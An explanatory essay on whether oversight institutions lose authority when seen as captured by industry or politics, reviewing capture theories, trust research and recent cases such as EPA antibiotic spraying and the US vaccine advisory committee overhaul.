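# Whether Oversight Institutions Lose Authority When They Are Seen as Captured

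## What capture, perceived capture and authority mean

Most modern governments hand some decisions to specialised bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. A food agency can pull a product off the shelves, a nuclear regulator licenses reactors, and a medicines agency decides which vaccines doctors may give. One of the most common complaints about these oversight bodies is what scholars call capture, which means that a body serves a private or partisan interest instead of the public it exists to protect.

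An oversight body can be captured by the companies it oversees, through jobs, funding, information or lobbying (industry capture), or by a government or party that bends its findings to its own ends (political capture). Perceived capture is the belief that either has happened, whether or not it has. The belief itself matters because the body's authority consists of firms and people complying with it, politicians backing it, and the public believing what it announces.

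### The classic accounts

Early theorists worried almost entirely about capture by industry. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the Princeton political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle. Organised groups press for a law, and a young commission starts work in a crusading spirit with the public watching. Then public attention drifts elsewhere, and the commission settles into routine and can hardly defend its budget without help from the industry it regulates. In this account, the public's loss of interest is enough to cause capture, even without bribery. In old age the commission protects the status quo, with too few staff and a backlog of cases, until a newly discovered problem prompts a new law.

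*The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 paper by the Chicago economist George Stigler, gave a harsher account. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation deliberately and shape it for their own benefit. They want the state to provide cash subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products, and legally enforced price-fixing. His main example was the weight limits that every state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to them. If railroads had influenced the limits, they should have been looser where rail hauls were long, because trucks were less of a threat there. Across 48 states, limits were looser where rail hauls were long, where farmers owned more trucks, and where roads were better. Together, these three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only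 a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Road quality stands in for the public's interest in undamaged highways, so even this example doesn't show the influence of industry alone.

Richard Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought the life-cycle version barely counted as a theory. He argued that it didn't explain why regulated firms, rather than their customers, should win over an agency. It also couldn't predict whom the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the US transport regulator, would favour when it oversaw railroads, truckers and barge lines at once. The ICC's history was also the reverse of what the life-cycle version predicts. Railroads had supported the original law of 1887 because it propped up their cartels, while later amendments, such as the one that let the commission cap rates, were harder on them.

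### Why capture is hard to prove

Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained from it. Every rule benefits someone, so this method always finds a winner, which is one of the main complaints in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the standard modern treatment. They define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges capture must therefore give a falsifiable account of the public interest, document a shift in policy away from it, and show that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift, hard enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Accusers usually skip the last step and show only that the industry had a motive.

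Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high bar will miss some real cases. They accept this because they think over-diagnosis is the more common error and tends to bring calls to abolish the agency. They treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, while under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public still gains on balance. The distinction depends on results, not motives, so an agency that cares only about the industry's welfare could still count as weakly captured. They also separate the older worry about rules that shut out competitors from "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Most recent accusations are of corrosive capture.

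Even careful observers will disagree about whether a particular regulator has been captured. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explains why in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. Lobbying is visible, but detecting its influence means estimating what the regulator would have done without it. If lobbying cuts the cost of a rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the industry is better off than if it had not lobbied but worse off than with no rule. Whether the public lost anything depends on how strict the rule should have been, which is often the point in dispute. Laziness and incompetence can also produce the same bad outcomes as capture. No index ranks US agencies by how captured they are, and people on the left tend to see capture in weak enforcement, while people on the right tend to see it in strict rules that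 burden small firms.

Political capture is also hard to identify because elected governments are entitled to change policy. A minister who loosens a safety standard and defends the choice in public has not captured the agency. The charge of capture becomes plausible when the minister gets the agency to report that the looser standard is just as safe.

### The usual channels

The channel of capture that journalists notice first is the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and firms. In a follow-up article in 1972, Stigler traced 75 living former members of federal commissions and found that 25 were practising law, 14 were in business and only three had won a seat in Congress. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a run of industry-friendly decisions and left about a year later for a senior job at a regulated company. They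 call capture in this case plausible but not proven. But Posner pointed out that a regulator who hopes for a good private job also has reason to do impressive work.

Funding can also expose an agency to capture. Some agencies are funded partly by fees from the firms they oversee; US drug companies, for instance, have paid for much of the government's review of new medicines since 1992. Fees make an agency depend on industry, while tax funding makes it depend on politicians, particularly when they renew it every year. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, found that 88% had annual rather than multi-year budgets, and counted this as a risk of undue influence. It is not obvious that any funding model avoids both kinds of dependence.

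Regulators also depend on firms for information, and the trouble is that this dependence is often useful, because firms know their own products best. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on US artificial intelligence policy in early 2024 about how industry exerts influence. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and control over what policymakers get to know in nine. Revolving doors were not among the most-cited channels. Bernstein made a similar observation in a 1961 article, *The Regulatory Process*, writing that the line between regulating an industry and promoting it blurs where a technology is new and changing fast.

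A regulator who hears mostly from one side may also come to think like that side, which scholars call cultural capture. ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, describes US financial supervisors before the 2008 crash this way. Many made decisions that look bad in retrospect, but there was no evidence that anyone paid them to, and they seem to have believed they were serving the public. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this counts as capture only if banks set out to shape those beliefs at the public's expense.

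Political appointments are the main way parties capture oversight institutions. The standard defence is formal independence, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* describes as a combination of fixed terms, limits on dismissal, and adjudication at a distance from daily politics. No agency has all of these features, and they may also backfire. Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 agencies in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. The study found that people with ties to a governing party were much more likely to get the job when the agency had greater legal independence. A proposed explanation is that ministers who can no longer give orders choose people they expect to act as they want without being told. Party ties do not prove that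 findings are biased, and Ennser-Jedenastik does not assume that partisan appointees are less competent.

Some governments control agencies more directly. Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban (2025), in *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State?*, list laws that return an agency's powers to a ministry and appointments based on loyalty, with examples from Hungary, Poland, Brazil and Turkey. They also include the Trump administration's orders requiring White House review of independent agencies' decisions.

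### Being captured and looking captured

Ordinary observers judge whether an agency is captured from the job moves and funding they see, and perhaps from a disaster, rather than by applying a three-part test. They can therefore believe an agency is captured when it is not, or miss capture when it exists. American history has a possible example of each combination of belief and fact.

| | Widely seen as captured | Not widely seen as captured |
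|---|---|---|
| Captured | Civil Aeronautics Board, 1970s (industry's intent unproven) | Interstate Commerce Commission, 1890s (disputed) |
| Not captured | Minerals Management Service, 2010 (disputed) | National Transportation Safety Board (rests on reputation) |

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly where. By Stigler's account, it had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Critics called it a cartel manager in Senate hearings in 1975, and Congress later abolished it. Carpenter and Moss regard it as the closest thing to a proven American case of capture, but even there they find evidence that airlines caused the policy elusive.

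The ICC is relevant here because of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the commission's repeal. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision itself was almost entirely nominal. If he was right, the commission was ideal for the industry because it was captured but the public trusted it. But the letter is partly a forecast by an interested party. It does not show what the commission did, and Posner's point about the commission's later, tougher powers counts against Olney's view.

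The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore oil drilling when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. Reporters described inspectors carousing with industry managers, and a *Wall Street Journal* columnist called the agency a "rubber stamp for BP". Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency is one of several in Carpenter and Moss's volume that find capture is diagnosed too often. The agency also collected the government's oil revenue, which is another possible reason for leniency. Many people would still consider it captured.

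The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and issues recommendations, but it is not strictly a regulator because it cannot compel anyone to follow them. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. Few people accuse it of serving airlines or manufacturers, though a lack of accusations is weaker evidence of independence than a test would be.

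In the table's columns, "widely seen" combines the views of people who may disagree completely. Half of a country may think industry has captured an agency while the other half thinks the opposing party has.

### Measuring authority

Compliance means firms and people doing what the body requires or advises. Researchers measure it with inspection records, violation counts and vaccination rates, or, less reliably, by asking people what they intend to do. A firm that despises its regulator may still comply to avoid a fine, so compliance with voluntary advice is a better test of respect than compliance with enforceable rules.

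Political support shows up in budgets, in statutory powers, and in whether governments let an agency's leaders finish their terms. Weingast (1978), for example, used congressional appropriations to test rival theories of capture. But capture could itself increase an agency's budget. Bernstein's ageing commission keeps its funding because the industry speaks up for it. An agency without industry backing may have no one to defend it. Yesilkagit and colleagues argue that many regulators, unlike courts and central banks, lack any visible constituency that would do so.

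Credibility is belief in what the body says. Researchers measure it by asking people directly in surveys, or by giving people the same message under the names of different agencies and comparing the responses. Sales figures after a food recall show whether belief changed behaviour. Belief in warnings and belief in reassurances need to be measured separately, because someone who suspects an agency of serving industry might well believe its warning that a danger is real but dismiss its reassurance that a danger is absent or controlled.

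Capture, perceived capture and authority are easily confused with trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy. Trust is willingness to rely on a body's judgement without checking it. Trustworthiness is whether the body deserves that reliance, whatever people think. Olney's railroad commission, if the letter was accurate, was trusted but did not deserve to be. Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed, even by those who dislike the decision. A voter can accept that a regulator's scientists are competent and still think that elected politicians should make the decision. Better science would not resolve that objection, because it concerns legitimacy. Low trust also does not imply a wish for less oversight. Carpenter and Moss cite polls from around 2010 in which fewer than 20% of Americans trusted the federal government, while 73% wanted stricter regulation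 of food safety.

AI safety institutes, which several governments have founded since 2023, depend unusually heavily on credibility. They test advanced AI models and study the risks, usually with the developer's cooperation and without power to block a release. A nuclear regulator can shut a reactor even if nobody believes it, but an institute's findings change something only if developers, legislators or the public choose to act on them. Institutes are also exposed to industry influence from the start, because they rely on the companies for access and often for technical knowledge, and to political influence, because they answer to governments. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that US AI policy was already captured, but the word was still used heavily, sometimes by AI companies and investors in ways that seemed self-serving to Wei and colleagues.

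## Four views of what perceived capture does

Scholars disagree about whether a regulator loses its hold on firms and citizens once they believe it is captured. People who accuse a regulator of capture usually assume that it does. Some scholars agree, because they think authority rests on a belief that the agency is fair, which perceived capture destroys. Others think people judge an agency by the party that runs it, so that "captured" mostly means "run by the other side". Scholars of law enforcement tend to think that penalties, habit and trusted go-betweens make people comply whatever they think of the agency. Some philosophers and risk researchers welcome distrust of a captured agency, and want agencies to deserve trust before they seek it. Most of these scholars were writing about other subjects, such as policing or party politics, so applying their theories to a regulator that looks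 captured requires a further inference.

### Authority as a belief in fairness

In *Why People Obey the Law*, the American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that most people obey the law, even when they are unlikely to be caught, because they see the authorities as legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience. According to *Obeying the Law in America*, nearly everyone in the United States accepts a duty to follow even laws they consider mistaken.

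Tyler argues that an authority's legitimacy comes mostly from how it behaves and much less from what it delivers. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, extend the theory to health agencies. In their account, people judge how an authority makes decisions, including whether they had a say and whether officials were neutral and consistent. They also judge how it treats them, including whether officials respect them and mean well. People who think the procedure is fair feel obliged to accept the result, and they then comply without supervision, even when the decision goes against them. For example, about 30% of people who called the police for help reported that the problem was not solved, but this affected their opinion of the police less than how officers had handled the request.

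Tyler and Mentovich do not discuss capture, but it would break the sequence at the first step, because an agency that serves industry is neither neutral nor well-meaning. A mother may accept an inconvenient vaccine schedule if she thinks officials weighed the evidence honestly, but she has no reason to defer to them if she thinks they were favouring the manufacturer. Results play only a minor role in the theory, so an agency could get every decision right and still lose legitimacy because people think it is captured.

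The agency then has to rely on inspections and fines, which cost money and may make matters worse. Tyler and Mentovich cite evidence that people who obey out of fear gradually lose any inner reason they had for obeying, an effect known as crowding out. The agency therefore needs more surveillance to keep them complying.

Tyler's main evidence was a telephone survey of 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom he interviewed again a year later. The survey relied on people's own reports of lawbreaking, and in the first round no one admitted ever taking an inexpensive item from a shop. Tyler offered finer gradations near "never" in the second round, but people who claim to respect the law may still overstate how well they obey it. The findings may also apply less well to regulators than to police. Many people have dealt with a police officer, but very few have met a nuclear inspector, so their opinion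 of the inspector's fairness comes from the news and from politicians.

*Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, gives a reason to expect the damage to last. Slovic asked students how 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers, and bad news changed it much more than good news did. He thought this was partly because bad events are specific and easy to notice, while safe operation consists of many uneventful days. People also give bad events more weight and find sources of bad news more credible. Distrust then reinforces itself, because people who distrust an authority avoid contact with it and assume the worst about what it does next. Perceived capture fits this pattern well, since a chief inspector's move to a regulated company is more likely to make the news than twenty years of honest inspections.

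*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had the greater effect, but the study also examined how far people's existing beliefs shaped their reactions. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that people's initial trust in the nuclear or food industry mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad. An agency with a strong reputation might therefore withstand a damaging story better than an agency with a weaker one.

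In *Risk Communication and Management in the Twenty-First Century* (2004), Ragnar Lofstedt, who studies risk management, applied the argument to regulators after scandals. He wrote that for much of the twentieth century, European regulators settled rules with industry leaders and trade unions behind closed doors. By today's standards these regulators looked captured, but in a 1979 survey only 4% of British respondents thought that close collaboration between regulators and industry was improper. In the 1990s, British ministers kept assuring the public that BSE ("mad cow disease") could not pass to humans, even after it had begun to cross between species. In 1999, the Belgian government was slow to disclose that dioxin had got into animal feed. Two ministers resigned, and voters threw out the ruling party.

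Lofstedt thinks the loss of trust then changed how people saw risk in general. People who distrust regulators see dangers as larger, so they worry about things that regulators call safe, such as farmed salmon or the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Regulators who fear another scandal become more cautious. Lofstedt, Bouder and colleagues (2009), in *The changing nature of communication and regulation of risk in Europe*, add that power moves to campaigners and outside academics, partly because people suspect regulators of a "cosy relationship with industry".

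Lofstedt cites polls in which British trust in policymakers fell from 39% in 1974 to 22% in 1996, and Swedish trust from 65% in 1968 to 30% in 1999. These polls cover decades and concern policymakers in general, so they cannot show that scandals caused most of the decline or that trust in regulators fell as much.

De Maria, Branda and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about vaccines in *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*. Their review concludes that trust in institutions is among the strongest predictors of whether people accept vaccination, and that giving people more information does little once they distrust the source. But trust may predict vaccination without causing it, since someone's politics might explain both their distrust of the health ministry and their refusal of the vaccine.

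Scholars who see authority this way disagree about whether it can be restored. Tyler's theory implies that visibly fair procedures should rebuild legitimacy. Lofstedt thought it highly unlikely that British regulators would regain the trust they had before BSE. But *Rebuilding regulatory trust*, a study of European financial regulation after the financial and eurozone crises, traces a gradual recovery in trust to public investigations of what had gone wrong, reforms that made a repeat less likely, and greater transparency.

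One experiment that Tyler helped run suggests a limit to what fair procedure can do. An experimenter treated students at the University of California, Berkeley disrespectfully while wearing either a Berkeley sweater or one from Stanford, its rival. The students' self-esteem fell only when the experimenter wore the Berkeley sweater. Tyler and Mentovich conclude that people care most about fair treatment when the authority represents a group they belong to. If voters think an agency belongs to the other party, fair procedure may not win them over.

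### "Captured" as "run by the other side"

The political scientists Hetherington and Rudolph argue in *Why Washington Won't Work* that Americans now place hardly any trust in the federal government when the opposing party controls it. This happens, they argue, because Republicans and Democrats have come to detest each other, and people do not trust what they detest. In an interview with Sides (2015), they described a 2010 survey, taken under the Democratic president Barack Obama, in which more than half of Republicans said they never trusted the government in Washington and only 2% said they trusted it most of the time.

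Trust in the executive branch now shifts sharply when the presidency changes parties. In the September 2025 poll reported in Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control*, 92% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats trusted it. The Republican figure was 83 points higher than a year earlier, when a Democrat was president. In the 1970s the gap between the parties averaged 26 points.

Some of this is probably trust in the president rather than in the government under him. Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology* covers a different question, whether people can rely on the government in Washington to do what is right. In September 2025 only 26% of conservative Republicans said they could always or mostly rely on it, up from 7% in May 2024. Among liberal Democrats the figure fell from 33% to 5%.

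For these swings to reach a regulator, people must connect it with the president, and television news makes this easy. In *Politics of Food*, Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) searched American TV transcripts from 2009 to 2024. When a station mentioned an agency's regulation, it named the president's administration within the same 15 seconds 37% of the time. The share was only slightly lower for formally independent agencies (34%) than for executive ones (40%).

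Party leaders may also shape what people count as capture. Donald Moynihan's *Trump has polarized how the public views politicization* compares surveys from 2024 and 2025 that asked whether presidents should be able to fill any government job with people who agree with their policies. About a third of Republicans said yes in 2024, and closer to two-thirds did a year later, as President Trump was purging the civil service. Democrats' views hardly moved. Moynihan draws his explanation from the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued that most people lack settled views on such matters and take them from their party's leaders. Partisans may then disagree about whether replacing career officials with loyalists is a takeover or the reversal of an earlier one.

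If this view is right, an agency's critics and defenders should switch sides after an election even if its staff and methods stay the same, and political support for the agency should shift with them. Hetherington and Rudolph argue that voters in the opposition party need some trust in government before they will give the president's ideas a chance, and that without it their representatives feel no pressure to cooperate. Longer bans on job moves between agencies and industry would do little to help, because industry ties are not what critics really object to.

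Attitudes to "the government" may not carry over to particular agencies. Hetherington and Rudolph themselves found that people trust named bodies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), much more than "the government in Washington". Moynihan notes that even the tax authority is more popular than the government as a whole, and that trust in an agency usually recovers after bad coverage. Party loyalty also cannot explain independents' low opinion of both the Biden and Trump governments. In 2024 and 2025, Gallup found their trust closer to that of the party out of power. Loyalty may also vary between the parties. LSE's *Republicans trust the government more than Democrats do under their own presidents* describes research by Davide Morisi in which conservatives' trust rose by up to 16 percentage points when their party held the presidency, while liberals' trust rose by less.

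Partisans may also have good reasons for changing their minds. If a president dismisses an agency's scientists and appoints loyalists, opponents who stop believing the agency are responding to evidence of political capture. Polls taken before and after an election cannot separate this response from dislike of the new president. Separating them requires a comparison in which the agency's conduct stays the same and only the party in charge changes.

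### Compliance without trust

Deterrence theory, the standard economic account of law enforcement, leaves out people's opinion of the regulator. Its modern form comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose that obeying a safety rule costs a firm *c*, that inspectors catch a violation with probability *p*, and that the fine is *F*. A firm that cares only about money obeys when

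*c* < *p* × *F*

If obeying costs $50,000 and the fine is $1 million, a 10% chance of detection is enough, because the expected fine is $100,000.

Perceived capture can still affect the result through *p*. A firm that thinks inspectors go easy on its industry will act as if *p* were lower. But a few well-publicised prosecutions should raise its estimate of *p* again, whether or not anyone thinks better of the agency. Perceived political capture could even increase compliance among firms that are out of favour with the government, since they would expect harsher treatment.

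Real firms care about more than money, and *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is the best-known attempt to take this into account. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that punishing every firm loses the goodwill of managers who wanted to obey, while trusting every firm invites cheating, so they recommend a pyramid of responses. An inspector starts at the bottom with advice and persuasion. If the firm does not cooperate, the inspector moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the inspector moves back down. Most cases end near the bottom because firms know that harsher penalties can follow.

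The pyramid explains how an agency can keep its authority over firms that distrust it, since even a cynical firm does better by settling early. But Ayres and Braithwaite only partly support the view that trust hardly matters. Persuasion works better on managers who respect the inspector, and the friendly, repeated dealings that make it work also make capture more likely. To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group a seat in the negotiations, access to the regulator's information, and the same right to prosecute as the regulator.

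Most citizens never deal with a regulator. A parent hears about a vaccine from the family doctor, and the school asks for proof of vaccination. A shopper buys what the supermarket stocks. The doctor, school and supermarket have already relied on the regulator's judgement, and parents and shoppers go along largely out of habit. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, suggest that patients trust doctors because doctors seem competent, share patients' concerns and say what they think. Even if a parent had a low opinion of the medicines agency, or no opinion, the child would still get the injection. Food purchases may be similarly stable. Burnitt and colleagues found that distrust of the EPA did not, on average, reduce what people would pay for orange juice.

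Tyler and Mentovich accept that penalties work under the right conditions. Cabin crew can easily enforce a smoking ban on an aircraft, but nobody can watch what people eat at home or whether they keep their distance from friends, so in such cases government depends on people's willingness to comply. A regulator with a handful of licensed firms is much better placed to rely on penalties than a health agency that wants millions of people to change their behaviour.

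Doctors and other go-betweens can also turn against the agency. If doctors come to think that the medicines agency serves drug companies, they will spread that distrust faster than any newspaper could, because their patients trust them. Legislators can repeal mandates when enough voters object, so vaccination rates could hold steady for years while support for the rules behind them weakened. A body that issues only advice has no penalties to enforce compliance if people stop trusting it.

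### Distrust as a healthy response

In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't. She does not think restoring trust is a sensible goal in itself. An institution deserves trust if it is honest, competent and reliable at the particular job in question. It cannot make people trust it, but it can be trustworthy and give them evidence to judge it by.

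By this standard, a captured agency should lose the public's trust. When journalists or outside experts notice that it has started to favour industry, people rely on it less and check its claims more. The agency loses influence it was misusing, and its leaders have a reason to reform. A captured agency is more dangerous if it keeps the public's confidence, as Olney expected the railroad commission to do.

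Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon, the psychologists who studied British attitudes to genetically modified food, offer a way to measure this attitude. In an earlier article, *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation* (2003), they reported that British answers about government and risk varied along two dimensions, general trust (which covered matters such as competence, care and openness) and scepticism about how the government makes its policies. They call high scores on both critical trust. Someone with critical trust relies on the regulator but wants to see its reasoning and who paid for the studies. High scepticism with low general trust is closer to rejection. A survey that asks only "how much do you trust this agency?" gives both kinds of people a middling or low score, though the first might follow the agency's advice and the second would not.

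The diabetes drug Avandia is a good example of useful distrust, although Lofstedt and colleagues treat it as a cautionary tale. They describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already lost public trust over the painkiller Vioxx when two outside researchers published an analysis of 42 trials in May 2007, which found 43% more heart attacks among patients on Avandia. Unpublished analyses by the manufacturer and the FDA had also suggested a higher risk, so the outsiders gave patients a warning that the regulator had not. Monthly US prescriptions for Avandia fell from about a million to 436,000 by September, while its main competitor gained only about 100,000. Some patients may have switched to other drugs, but Lofstedt and colleagues believe that many stopped treatment.

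A paper on financial regulation, summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), argues that neither coerced obedience nor trust among insiders can replace a public system in which regulators keep demonstrating their honesty and competence and others can challenge them. Some laws reflect a similar idea. The legal scholar Marta Morvillo points out that under the EU's general food law, the European Food Safety Authority is meant to be a point of reference because of its independence, the quality of its science and the openness of its procedures. These qualities would make trust in the authority reasonable.

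All of this depends on people being able to tell a captured agency from an honest one, which is hard even for specialists. In a passage that Lofstedt and colleagues quote, O'Neill observes that transparency mainly helps expert critics, who have the time and ability to use the information, and that the media and campaign groups are generally exempt from similar requirements. Citizens who cannot check an agency must rely on critics they also cannot check, some of whom gain money or attention by exaggerating risks.

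Distrust may also fail to produce reform. Carpenter and Moss link loose accusations of capture to calls for abolishing agencies, and suspect that the accusations also feed a wider fatalism about government. If people conclude that every regulator ends up captured, a regulator gains nothing by being honest.

### What each view predicts

The four views lead to different expectations about what happens when people come to see an oversight body as captured.

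| | Compliance | Political support | Warnings and reassurances | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief in fairness** | Falls, most of all where nobody is watching | Falls across parties | People doubt reassurances most, and fear of the risk grows | Slow and perhaps incomplete; needs visibly fair procedures |
| **Party in charge** | Voluntary compliance falls among the other party's voters | Changes sides when the government changes | Each party believes the body when its own side runs it | Comes with the next election, for one side only |
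| **Penalties, habit and go-betweens** | Changes little while enforcement is credible | Lasts while legislators keep the mandates | Matter little if doctors and other go-betweens still pass them on | Restore enforcement; trust is secondary |
| **Healthy distrust** | Falls where the body's advice is suspect and holds elsewhere | Shifts toward reform | People believe warnings that hurt the suspected master and check reassurances that help it | Remove the capture and let outsiders verify |

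Those who see authority as a belief in fairness and those who see distrust as healthy make much the same prediction about an agency that really is captured. They disagree about agencies falsely accused of capture. If distrust is mostly healthy, an honest agency should recover once people can examine its record. If Slovic is right about bad news, the accusation will do lasting harm even after an inquiry clears the agency. A regulator that hires from industry under presidents of both parties can also show whether people object to industry ties or to the president. If they object to industry ties, suspicion should stay steady. If they object to the president, it should move from one party's supporters to the other's when the presidency changes party.

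## Do people react to industry ties or to the party in power?

Voters who stop trusting an agency after their party loses the presidency may be reacting to the new president or to what the agency has started doing. To separate these explanations, Burnitt and colleagues looked for a decision that two rival administrations had defended with the same evidence.

### The same case under two presidents

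The researchers found a suitable case in Florida's orange groves. Citrus greening, an incurable bacterial disease spread by insects, reached the state in 2005, and citrus production has since fallen by 90%. Growers wanted to spray their trees with streptomycin, an antibiotic that doctors also prescribe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave its final approval on 12 January 2021, eight days before President Trump left office. Campaign groups sued in March, and the agency, by then under President Biden, defended the decision in court using the same scientific report. The researchers could therefore truthfully attribute the EPA's argument for spraying to either administration.

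In April and May 2024, the researchers recruited 5,566 Democrats through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone read about the disease and the spraying. A control group, a fifth of the sample, read nothing about the safety dispute. The others read the main objections: the European Union and Brazil do not allow the practice, it may breed resistant bacteria, and exposure to antibiotics might affect people's health. They then read the EPA's reply. The text was identical, but half saw it attributed to the agency under Biden, with his photograph, and half to the agency under Trump, with his.

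In the Biden group, 28.6% wanted the spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1% in the Trump group. Trust in the EPA's scientific evaluation was 0.37 standard deviations lower in the Trump group, so roughly 64% of the Biden group trusted the evaluation more than the average reader in the Trump group did. Participants could also donate any part of a $1 bonus to a nonpartisan campaign group that had joined the lawsuit. The Trump group gave 39.4% of the bonus and the Biden group gave 34.3%.

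The EPA is a frequent target in party politics, so the effect might have been specific to that agency. To check, the researchers replaced its name with "the relevant regulatory agency" for some participants, and the gap between the Biden and Trump groups was about the same. They also asked participants to guess what percentage of Democrats supported the spraying. The Biden group guessed 52% and the Trump group 34%, so people expected the president's name to affect fellow Democrats' support more than twice as much as it did.

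The gap between the two presidents was also small compared with the combined effect of the objections and the EPA's reply. In the control group, 46.9% wanted the spraying to stay legal. Reading the objections along with a reply from their own party's EPA cut Democrats' support by 18 points, and putting Trump's name on the reply cut it by a further 7.5. The experiment did not test the objections and the reply separately, but the agency's reassurance does not seem to have undone the worrying claim, even among people who liked the president.

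Distrust did not change what people would pay for orange juice. Three days after the first survey, the researchers began inviting participants who drank it to a seemingly unrelated study of grocery shopping, run under a different university's name. Four thousand of them chose between an $8 gift card for juice and various sums of cash. The card was worth $1.69 on average to the Trump group, $1.61 to the Biden group and $1.64 to the control group. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the study was large enough to make a drop of more than about five cents unlikely. But people valued the card so little that their valuations had little room to fall. Occasional drinkers may have reacted more than habitual ones, but the evidence for this is weak, and neither group's change was distinguishable from zero.

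The researchers used only Democrats because Prolific did not have enough Republicans. The experiment shows that Democrats can trust an agency less under an opposing president's name than under their own party's, even if its evidence stays the same. It does not show whether Republicans react the same way to a Democratic president, or as strongly. It also does not show whether Trump's name lowered trust or Biden's raised it, because nobody read the EPA's reply without a president's name attached. Most participants had barely heard of citrus greening, and people may rely more on the president's name when they know little else.

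A subtler problem is that people can infer industry ties from the president's name. A Democrat might distrust Trump's EPA because she expects it to favour growers and pesticide makers, in which case she would be reacting to suspected industry capture. The experiment held the science constant, but it could not control what people assumed about who had influenced the agency.

### The vaccine committee

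In June 2025 the US government removed a group of advisers it accused of being too close to industry, so the public could react to industry ties and to the party in power at once. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who should get which vaccines, and its votes help determine which vaccines insurers must pay for. On 9 June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine". Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticised Covid-19 vaccines.

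Kennedy accused the committee of being captured by industry, but his announcement also gave a partisan reason for dismissing its members. The Biden administration had appointed all 17, and Kennedy noted that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. The evidence for his accusation was weak by then. In a 2025 *JAMA* study, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of committee members reporting a conflict of interest had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

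The CDC then stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns in December 2025, and announced a shorter childhood schedule in January 2026. Between October and January, the number of diseases for which it recommended routine vaccination fell from 17 to 11. Kennedy predicted that the new schedule would rebuild trust in public health.

If conflicts of interest were what bothered people, his prediction should have come true, at least among those who worried about drug companies. But when KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, asked adults who had heard about the new schedule, 53% said it made them trust the federal health agencies less and 14% said more. Eighty per cent of the Democrats asked said they trusted the agencies less, while about half of the Republicans said it made no difference. Even among supporters of Make America Healthy Again, Kennedy's own movement, 28% trusted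 the agencies more and 27% less. The question was about the schedule, not the committee, so some people who trusted the agencies less may have approved of the dismissals.

*One Year In* (2026), a national poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, found that 31% thought federal health agencies had reduced financial corruption and conflicts of interest since early 2025. Half of Republicans thought so, compared with 14% of Democrats. In the same poll, 68% of adults, including 54% of Republicans, thought leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on the agencies' recommendations.

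### Why the polls give different levels

All the main polls show that trust in the CDC has fallen since Trump returned to office, but they differ on how far it fell and which party now trusts the agency more. The drop was largest in the Harvard poll, from 77% in March 2025 to 50% a year later, and much smaller in repeated surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026).

| Poll | Question about the CDC | All adults | By party |
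|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health | Do you trust its recommendations to improve health? | 77% (March 2025) to 50% (March 2026) | Democrats 92% to 34%; independents 77% to 47%; Republicans 63% to 67% |
| KFF | Do you trust it for reliable information about vaccines? | 47% (January 2026) | Democrats 88% (September 2023) to 55%; independents 46%; Republicans 43% |
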